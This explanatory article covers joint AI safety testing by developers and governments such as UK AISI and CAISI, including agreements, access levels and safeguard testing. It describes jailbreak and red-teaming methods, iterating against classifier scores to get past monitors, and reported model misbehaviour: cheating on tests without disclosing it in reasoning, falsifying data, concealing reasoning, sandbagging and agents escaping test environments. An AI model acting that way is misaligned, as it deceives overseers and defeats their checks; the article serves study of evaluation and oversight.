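# Joint safety evaluation programmes between AI developers and governments

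## What a joint evaluation programme is and how the first ones began

A joint evaluation programme is a standing arrangement under which an AI developer and a government body test the developer's models together, or share the means of testing them. Usually the developer gives the government body access to a new model before releasing it (pre-deployment testing). The government's staff look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and report their findings to the developer while it can still make changes. The two best-known government evaluators are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both work with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and depend on those companies' consent.

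CAISI can evaluate some models without asking anyone. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. This Chinese model has open weights, which means anyone can download and run it, so the government tested it without a joint programme. Joint evaluation matters for models that exist only on a developer's own computers, especially those not yet released to the public.

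### Company tests, audits and inspections

Developers test their own models constantly, with deeper access than any outsider gets, but they have a conflict of interest because they both judge whether a model is safe to sell and earn money from selling it.

An outsider carries out a commercial audit, but the client pays and usually agrees the scope. The client typically wants a judgement against a known standard that it can show to customers. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say they would like UK AISI to help the market for these audits grow, with Britain's accreditation service certifying the firms. They concede that this would take the institute beyond its present remit as a security research body.

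A joint evaluation also differs from a regulator's inspection. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, makes the comparison with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes vehicles into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. CAISI, by contrast, works through voluntary agreements. UK AISI relies on goodwill because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. That goodwill looked less secure after the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to let US agencies review new models first.

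### What each side lacks

The developer has the model, the computers to run it and the engineers who trained it. The engineers are important because a model's score depends on its scaffolding (the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps), the budget for each attempt and the skill of whoever sets it up. An unskilled tester can easily conclude, wrongly, that a model is harmless, and a government evaluator runs this risk whenever it works without the developer's help.

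Governments hold knowledge that companies cannot buy or may not lawfully possess. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because US law classifies their design and the Energy Department guards much of that knowledge. A developer whose staff hold no security clearance cannot write a realistic test on the subject or mark a model's answers, because its engineers would not recognise a correct one.

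The gap is narrower in biology, because much of the science is in journals and a company can hire biologists. But those biologists are unlikely to know which steps real attempts to make a weapon have failed at, or what hostile groups are trying now. Defence laboratories are more likely to know. Silicon Republic's *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025) reported that UK AISI took on the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a partner in February 2025.

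Cyber security is the field where governments have the least exclusive knowledge, because private firms also know a great deal about breaking into networks. UK AISI built its hardest test network to date with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design. GCHQ has the advantage of also seeing attacks that victims never make public.

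A company can recruit retired weapons scientists, but it has no electoral mandate to decide how much risk a population should bear. Governments also use test results in ways that developers do not. UK AISI shared its findings from the SpecterOps network with the prime minister before he spoke publicly about control over AI on 30 November 2026, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. When the institute published the findings the next day, the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their defences.

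### Testing capabilities and testing safeguards

Evaluators test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitors and account rules that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The two tests need different access, and mistaking either for the other leads to wrong conclusions.

If an evaluator asks an ordinary commercial model to plan a cyberattack and the model refuses, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model could have done it. To measure that ability, the evaluator needs a helpful-only model, a version with some or all refusals removed. Developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's announcement of CAISI's May 2026 agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

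UK AISI's network test, Zero Energy, is a capability test of this kind. It simulates the computers of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The model starts on one machine with network access but no login for the company's systems, and must seize administrative control of the research section by recovering a particular password hash (the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password). UK AISI tells the model only its objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI ran the models with safeguards disabled.

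According to TRT Haber, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections. This does not rebut the result, because the test measured what the model could do without protections. Zero Energy was not designed to determine whether a customer could get the same help.

Even as a measure of capability, the result has limits. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes UK AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since more money or better scaffolding might take the models further. But the network had no human defenders, and a router fault gave the models an easier start than the designers intended, as Help Net Security notes. The findings are therefore a floor only for performance on that network, and do not show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

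For a safeguard test, by contrast, the evaluator needs the product as customers will use it, with every filter and account rule switched on, and acts as a determined abuser would. This is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The testers rephrase forbidden requests, split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, or look for wording that switches off refusals altogether. They measure how much time and skill a breach takes and whether the same trick works on other requests. The result may no longer apply if the developer changes a filter between the test and the release, so evaluators want to know how the safeguards work as well as test them from outside.

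The capability and safeguard results only make sense together. Safeguards hardly matter if a model cannot do the harmful thing. Once it can, they provide most of the protection, but they no longer apply if someone steals the model's weights and runs them elsewhere. The capability result shows how much harm the model could do in that case.

### The bodies and their names

The American evaluator has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order, placing it within NIST, a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. It became CAISI in June 2025. By 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The likely reason is Executive Order 14434. *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence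 Office*, published by The Vanguard USA, a small outlet relying on Military.com, reports that the order told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence. The latest change looks cosmetic, since the task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI remains the most convenient name for the agency across all three periods.

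CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who take part in national security testing, and coordinates with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's, as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. Its legal basis was also weak. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill that June to write CAISI into law. By November CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally, as ABC News reported.

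The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and took its present name in February 2025. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister on 20 July 2026, dissolved that department, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Verdict, *The fall of DSIT*). The government website lists the institute under the Cabinet Office, but the institute's own site continued to list the old department after the move. According to that site, the institute has over 100 technical staff, including former senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

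The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and is closer to a regulator than the American and British bodies, which rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. It helps enforce the EU's AI Act, and Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model in certain circumstances even if the developer objects. The office can also cooperate with developers.

Governments launched an international network of national AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations like UK AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The network works on testing methods and has published a list of practices and open questions for measuring AI systems.

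### From Bletchley to five agreements

Joint testing got its first broad endorsement on 2 November 2023, the second day of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the ten countries, the European Union and the developers that recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. The developers were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. These governments and companies envisaged testing models before and after release for national security risks and wider harms to society. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving judgements about safety "solely with the companies". The endorsement was a statement of intent and did not commit any company to hand over a particular model.

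The American agreements followed on 29 August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute announced a memorandum of understanding (a written agreement on cooperation, usually without legal force) with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for the institute to access each company's major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

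In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to work on criminal misuse with the interior ministry. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, interpreted the British institute's partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using AI in defence and national security.

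The U.S. government followed on 3 June with a harsher tone. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. He also promised to keep AI systems secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025), commenting the next day, found the statement's language somewhat contradictory.

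The tasks changed less than the rhetoric. CAISI was still responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading evaluations, but its focus narrowed to "demonstrable risks" such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The 2024 agreements had referred more loosely to a range of risk areas.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers in its announced programme to five. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directives. According to NIST, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. All five developers had been on the Bletchley list. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Mistral had also been on it, but neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement names them.

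Britain widened its offer on 30 November 2026, when Burnham offered companies UK AISI's help with independent evaluation and made the institute's expertise available to other countries (10 Downing Street, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*).

### What the two sides exchange

Access, methods and people pass between developers and governments in these programmes. Access covers the models, with or without safeguards, and enough information to test them properly. Methods are the test questions, simulated networks and software that evaluators use to measure a model. UK AISI's evaluation framework, Inspect, is open source, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. People move by changing jobs or on secondment, a temporary posting after which the employee returns.

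Each exchange depends on conditions that are hard to meet. A developer that lends out a model with its refusals removed hands over the most dangerous version of its most valuable product, so it wants written terms and secure computers. A government weapons expert cannot explain a classified answer to an engineer who has no clearance. Someone on secondment has loyalties to both their employer and their host. A model told to attack a simulated network must not reach a real one, and someone must be responsible for the damage if it does. The evaluators need overseers whom neither the developers nor a minister with an interest in the result can pressure. Because either side can usually withdraw, each must continue to trust the other to keep its secrets and act on the test results.

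## What the agreements commit each side to

Developers and governments have put some of these conditions in writing, but only part of that writing is public. NIST announced the American agreements in notices of a few paragraphs and has not published the agreements themselves. Britain has disclosed more. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed UK AISI at the time, published three memoranda in full: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Most of each memorandum concerns other matters, such as AI in public services, and at most a paragraph covers the institute's work. Companies have published some of the missing details. Microsoft's *Advancing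 AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes its agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI.

| Agreement | Date | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI with Anthropic and with OpenAI | August 2024 | NIST's announcement |
| The same two, renegotiated | By May 2026 | A sentence in NIST's next announcement |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | NIST's announcement, Microsoft's summary |
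| UK with Anthropic | February 2025 | Full text |
| UK with OpenAI | July 2025 | Full text |
| UK with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Full text |
| UK AISI with Google DeepMind, on research | December 2025 | A summary from each side |
| UK AISI with Microsoft | May 2026 | Microsoft's summary |

The three British memoranda are, by their own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. NIST called the 2024 agreements MOUs, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying the renegotiated partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". NIST described its arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only as "agreements", so it is unclear whether a court could enforce any of their terms.

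### When access starts

In the 2024 memoranda, developers promised the US institute access to "major new models", but NIST did not explain which models count as major or how many days before release access begins. If access begins two days before release, an evaluator can run its automated tests but has little time to find the scaffolding that brings out a model's full ability, and the developer has almost no time to fix a fault before launch.

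The May 2026 announcement again gives no number of days. OpenAI confirmed that it had supplied GPT-5.5 for national security testing before launch, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul's report *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. US officials did not list the models they had tested or explain what they had renegotiated.

In Britain, testing began before developers signed the memoranda. Isaac and Larter (2025), who work at Google DeepMind, write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had partnered with the institute to test its most capable models since November 2023. That was two years before the company signed its memorandum. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda also refer to existing work with the institute. Developers must therefore have given the institute access under some earlier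 arrangement, written or informal, and could presumably keep doing so if their memoranda lapsed.

The commitments in the three texts vary in strength. Anthropic and DSIT "will continue" their research collaboration on capabilities and security risks. OpenAI's cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Only the Google DeepMind memorandum mentions access to models, with a promise of "priority technical access" for the institute. Neither side defined "priority", which could mean ahead of other outside testers or only ahead of the public. Anthropic's memorandum with the Australian Government (2026) provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute but does not mention access to models.

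### What evaluators may test

The American agreements narrowed in purpose along with CAISI's remit. The 2026 announcement concentrates on national security, and NIST attributes the renegotiation to directives from the commerce secretary and to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the plan put CAISI in charge of national security assessments of AI models. Under the plan, regulators were also to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, which gives a developer some reason to worry about who might receive its results.

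NIST also said the 2026 agreements are meant to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", a purpose absent from its 2024 notice. The government can now use a developer's test results to assess how American models compare with Chinese ones, as well as how dangerous the models are.

CAISI's description of its work gives some idea of the subjects tested. NIST lists capability evaluations in cyber security, chemistry and biology, and security tests for jailbreaks (wordings that get past a model's safeguards), prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read) and backdoors (hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model). The list describes the agency's work, and no published term shows whether a developer can exclude a subject.

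Microsoft's account is more specific. The company will work with CAISI on adversarial assessments, which look for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways a system fails. The two sides plan to develop shared datasets and procedures so that others can reproduce the tests. Microsoft's work with UK AISI has a wider remit, covering how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how conversational AI systems interact with users in sensitive contexts.

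The scope is wider still in the research memorandum that Google DeepMind and UK AISI announced in December 2025, on the same day as the company's broader memorandum with DSIT. It covers how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before it answers. It also covers AI's effect on the economy, for which researchers will simulate real work tasks and have experts score them. Isaac and Larter add a third topic, "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but still behaves in ways that harm people's wellbeing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* doesn't include that topic in its list of initial research areas. The two summaries also differ on what the sides will share. Google DeepMind offers its proprietary models, data and ideas, while the institute mentions only data and ideas. These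 differences don't necessarily mean that the two sides disagree, but outsiders can't check without the text of the memorandum.

### Secrets, results and publication

The British memoranda settle almost none of what a developer wants to know when it lends out a model: who may learn about its design, who owns what the evaluators discover and what they may publish. Google DeepMind and DSIT agreed to follow data protection law and to exchange no personal data without a separate agreement, but these terms do not protect the model's weights or the company's trade secrets. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI contain no confidentiality terms.

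None of the three agreements sets intellectual property terms for the testing. If UK AISI used software written by its own staff to find a new way round Google's safeguards, the memorandum would not determine whether Google could use that software on its later models, or whether the institute could describe the technique to OpenAI.

The parties have probably answered such questions in other documents. All three memoranda allow for separate binding agreements, and a company is unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without a non-disclosure agreement. No such agreement has been published, and neither have the confidentiality and intellectual property terms of the American agreements.

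More is known about who takes part in the American tests. Other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. Defence or intelligence experts may therefore study a model whose developer signed with a small agency in the Commerce Department. Under the 2024 announcement, Britain also had a role in giving feedback to the companies. That cooperation was still active in September 2025, when NIST (2025) credited joint work by CAISI and UK AISI with security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The May 2026 announcement does not mention Britain, so it is not publicly known whether CAISI may still share its findings under the renegotiated terms.

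The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The research memorandum between Google DeepMind and UK AISI does promise joint reports and publications, but that is an easier promise to keep than one to publish unwelcome test results. None of the published British texts gives the institute a right to publish over a developer's objection or gives the developer a veto. UK AISI did publish its Zero Energy results on OpenAI's models, under terms that are not public.

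No public evidence shows that a developer must act on what the evaluators find. NIST described the fixes it hoped for as "potential safety improvements" in 2024 and as "voluntary product improvements" in 2026. Under the published wording, a company could receive a worrying report and still release the model without changing it.

### Money, contracts and leaving

The British memoranda each cover both safety testing and commercial plans. Google DeepMind's includes a possible "Gemini for Government" offer to departments and a version of its Gemini model for schools in England. OpenAI's mentions possible investment in the government's AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres. A department that wants a company's investment has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and the drafters evidently saw part of this problem. Under its memorandum, Google DeepMind gains no advantage or disadvantage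 in later competitions for contracts by taking part, and both sides disclaim any intention to create a conflict of interest in procurement. The Australian Government went further in its memorandum with Anthropic and also ruled out preferential treatment in grants and regulatory decisions. These clauses address favours to the company but do not protect an evaluator whose minister wants a milder report.

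Under the Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda, either side can leave at any time, because none of them is binding or has a notice period. The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028. The other two have no end date. A developer's lawyers would also want to know whether the evaluators must delete their copy of the model and how long they may keep the records of its answers. If the parties have agreed on such terms, they have done so in unpublished documents.

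DSIT no longer exists, but the science secretary signed the Google DeepMind memorandum on behalf of the Crown, so it probably remained in effect after the department ended.

### A contract for joint research

American law offers a firmer instrument than an MOU, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). In March 2026 CAISI signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on other people's confidential data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as evaluation in which the model, the test questions or the underlying data stay secret. In joint testing, a developer could then have its model tested without handing it over, and a government could run a test without revealing the questions.

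Congress created the CRADA in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could work with outside partners. Both sides may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but only the partner may contribute money. The contract settles in advance who will own or license any inventions, and the laboratory may withhold commercially valuable results from freedom of information requests for up to five years. The published MOUs leave these questions of ownership and secrecy open.

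A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) suits a defined research project better than a stream of urgent tests on new models, because the two sides must first agree on a work plan. OpenMined does not develop frontier models, and NIST has not announced a CRADA for testing models from any of the five developers in CAISI's programme. A CRADA is still available to a developer that wants stronger guarantees.

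### Access under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that opened a second route to government testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which defends civilian networks) to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. They had to consult the commerce secretary, who was to act through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI.

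Under the framework, section 3(b) allows a developer to ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the NSA's director sets with a classified benchmark. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

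The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. The government could begin on 1 September, two months before the public launch. But the order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply.

Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements, and the order names several kinds:

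- confidentiality and nondisclosure, which restrict who may learn about the model and whom they may tell;
- cybersecurity, so that nobody steals the model from a government computer;
- insider risk, meaning theft or leaks by the government's own staff;
- intellectual property;
- use, which would limit what agencies may do with the model while they have it.

The limit on use may matter most to a developer, because agencies that defend and attack networks could use a highly capable hacking model as well as test it. The order leaves the content of all these protections to the framework, which the White House finalised on 3 August without disclosing the document (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Under section 5(c) of the order, it creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would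 have to rely on other law or on a separate contract.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, concludes that participation is optional and that the order creates no new civil liability. It advises developers to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of joining, and to check that their own security arrangements can handle government access.

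The bar governs only how officials may read section 3. It does not prevent Congress from passing a licensing law or the administration from using its powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers deciding whether to volunteer therefore know that the government has other ways to restrict a model.

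### What the European Union can demand

By contrast, since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require access to a general-purpose model and to fine a provider that refuses.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model when the documents it has obtained from the provider are not enough to show whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint outside experts. Under Article 101, a provider that withholds access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission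 require the provider to reduce it or to withdraw the model from the market.

In return, providers can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, a recourse that Trump's order doesn't offer. They can also see more of the rules in advance. Cooley contrasts the classified American threshold with the Act's public criteria for classifying risk. The main criterion for general-purpose models is computing power. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

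The EU's AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development work on a model before the provider puts it on the market. The Commission can therefore compel access to a model that Europeans already use, but is poorly placed to demand access to one still in development. CAISI and UK AISI, whose programmes are voluntary, do see such models because developers choose to show them.

### Voluntary terms or legal duties

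Speed is one of the better arguments for voluntary terms. The AI Act became law in August 2024, the same month Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US institute. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, before the Commission could demand its first. NIST has not given a breakdown of these evaluations, so although there were many, it is hard to tell how thorough they were. NIST also says it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology, which legislators can rarely do.

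Supporters can also argue that volunteers are more candid. A company that fears a fine has reason to let its lawyers decide what evaluators learn and to supply only what the law requires. Developers have gone beyond any legal requirement by giving CAISI models with their safeguards removed, and few companies would want a law to require this. The security improvements that NIST reported in 2025 support the argument too, since they came from joint work between the companies' engineers and two governments' evaluators. Cooperation can also survive a dispute, as when Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

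However, all this evidence that cooperation goes well comes from companies that volunteered, so it does not show what happens when a developer is unwilling. A developer has the most reason to refuse when it suspects that the result would delay a profitable launch, and a voluntary programme cannot require it to take part.

The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the order's voluntary structure could leave gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks. CAISI's agreements already have the first gap. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that every major American frontier developer had joined, but Meta was not one of the five that had. Meta later signed a White House accord on AI safety alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the administration evidently considers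 it a major developer.

The order's definition is deliberately limited to cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI's own agreements could still cover such a model if its developer had signed one. Nobody outside government can judge whether 30 days is long enough for the review without knowing what the testers do in that time.

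The same researchers warn that federal computers become a more attractive target for spies and criminals if they hold sensitive details about many companies' models. A legal duty would probably increase this risk, because more models would pass through the same systems.

Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, argues more broadly against relying on consent. Drug companies do not approve their own medicines and Boeing does not certify its own aircraft, he says, so it is strange to let AI companies police themselves after a summer in which their agents escaped test environments and hacked other firms. He quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write the Biden administration's voluntary pledges in 2023 and has since consulted for Anthropic. Buchanan says the government knew even then that pledges would not be enough. Sanger's argument is strong against self-policing but weaker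 against joint evaluation, where someone other than the company does at least part of the testing. The White House accord mostly provides for self-policing. Under it, the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

American experience also suggests that a duty may not last. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The MOUs with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted the order because the companies and the new administration both still wanted them. A statute would be harder to undo, and the Congressional Research Service lists one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of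 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before release.

Mandatory testing would also require enough staff to carry it out. The 2026 order relies on money that agencies already have, and CAISI's budget is small. If Congress required every large developer to submit its models now, CAISI's current staff would have to test more models, and those that now get a thorough test might get a superficial one.

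The stronger proposal combines the two approaches. A law would oblige developers to give access before release, and the two sides would negotiate the methods, the staff and the details. That would close the gap in coverage without asking legislators to specify how a helpful-only model should reach a government laboratory. The AI Act contains a modest version of this idea. Before it demands access, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards, and both sides know that the Commission can require access.

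## What evaluators are given, and how testing leads to fixes

Access to a model can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the weights. Broader access lets evaluators find more problems, but it also increases the developer's losses if something leaks. Developers do not always grant access in a fixed order. For example, a team may read a model's private reasoning without learning how its filters work.

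### Levels of access

An evaluator who has only the public product sees what any customer sees. This access works for testing the safeguards as a whole, but the evaluator cannot tell which layer of protection blocked a request, and the developer may ban the account before the tests are complete. The developer risks little beyond embarrassment, but its customers risk more because any flaw the evaluator finds has been open to attackers since launch.

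Early access lets the evaluator run the same tests while the developer still has time to change the product. UK AISI lost that chance in September 2026, when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing. A later review can still uncover problems, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes, but not in time to change the safeguards before launch. A developer that gives early access reveals its launch plans and the model's abilities, which competitors would like to know, and exposes itself to pressure to delay the launch.

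A few days may be too little time to evaluate a model. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still did not regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence about its character, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often included remarks that it was being tested.

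Helpful-only models let evaluators measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. On OpenAI's set of 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory biology, Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for the questions it refused. The adjustment only partly solves the problem, because the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. With a helpful-only model, the evaluator can get answers to all of them.

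But removing refusals does not always raise the score. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein's function, OpenAI reports 0.40 for Astra and 0.35 for a helpful-only version. On another biology test, the helpful-only version did slightly better. An evaluator who wants the highest estimate should therefore run both. The developer can limit the risk of theft by keeping the helpful-only model on its own servers and letting evaluators query it there.

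Safeguard prototypes and the documents that describe them help evaluators test the likely weak points first and switch off one layer to see whether the next one holds. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave government testers its safeguard designs, a list of known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests. It found that this let them focus on the most valuable areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". The same documents would show a criminal how the defences work, and a competitor could copy them.

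Many safeguards rely on a monitor, a second model that reads the conversation and decides whether to block it. An outside attacker learns only whether an attempt got through. An evaluator who can read the monitor's reasoning also learns why an attempt failed and how close it came. Anthropic gave testers similar information by showing them the live scores of its classifiers (models trained to recognise harmful content). If a change to an attempt lowers the score, the tester keeps it and tries another. This may be the kind of access developers are least comfortable giving, apart from access to the model's weights, because attackers could use a leaked record of it to get past the monitor until the company retrained it.

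Companies also use monitors to watch their own models for misbehaviour during internal work. UK AISI has a team that attacks these monitors too, and it published early lessons in July 2026.

An evaluator needs to see a model's reasoning to judge whether it breaks rules on purpose, but that evidence is getting weaker. When UK AISI looked for cheating in its own tests in 2026, every model it checked had tried to cheat, and the models often did not mention it in their written reasoning. OpenAI has also measured how well models can change their reasoning when instructed, for example by avoiding certain words. In reasoning texts of roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra succeeded 61% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16%. A model that can follow such instructions might also be able to leave out what an evaluator is looking for.

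The deepest access is to the model's internals, which are its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). Researchers hope to use these to detect things a model leaves out of its written reasoning, such as a decision to underperform on a test, known as sandbagging. UK AISI introduced its research on this "white box" approach in July 2025 and later that year published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging. A developer that shares its weights exposes the whole model to theft, and a thief could run it and remove its refusals. OpenAI encrypts Astra's weights even inside the company.

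Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists weights or activations among what it gave the two governments in 2025. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that researchers also received training data, which neither company mentions in its own account.

### OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest public description of deep access in use. In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. The work continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and the August launch of GPT-5. The two sides did not tie the work to either launch, so the evaluators could apply what they learned from one product to the next.

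OpenAI gave UK AISI:

- prototypes of safeguard systems that it had not released;
- helpful-only versions of its models;
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse;
- the chain of thought of its safety monitors;
- the option to have particular protections and account penalties turned off during a test.

The evaluators were looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on many different harmful requests. These matter more than a jailbreak that works on only one request, because someone trying to make a weapon would need help with a long series of problems. UK AISI's team included both biosecurity specialists and people who attack AI systems professionally. The testing involved getting a model to answer questions about pathogens and judging whether the answers were dangerous or only sounded dangerous, and an expert in one of these tasks may not be able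 to do the other.

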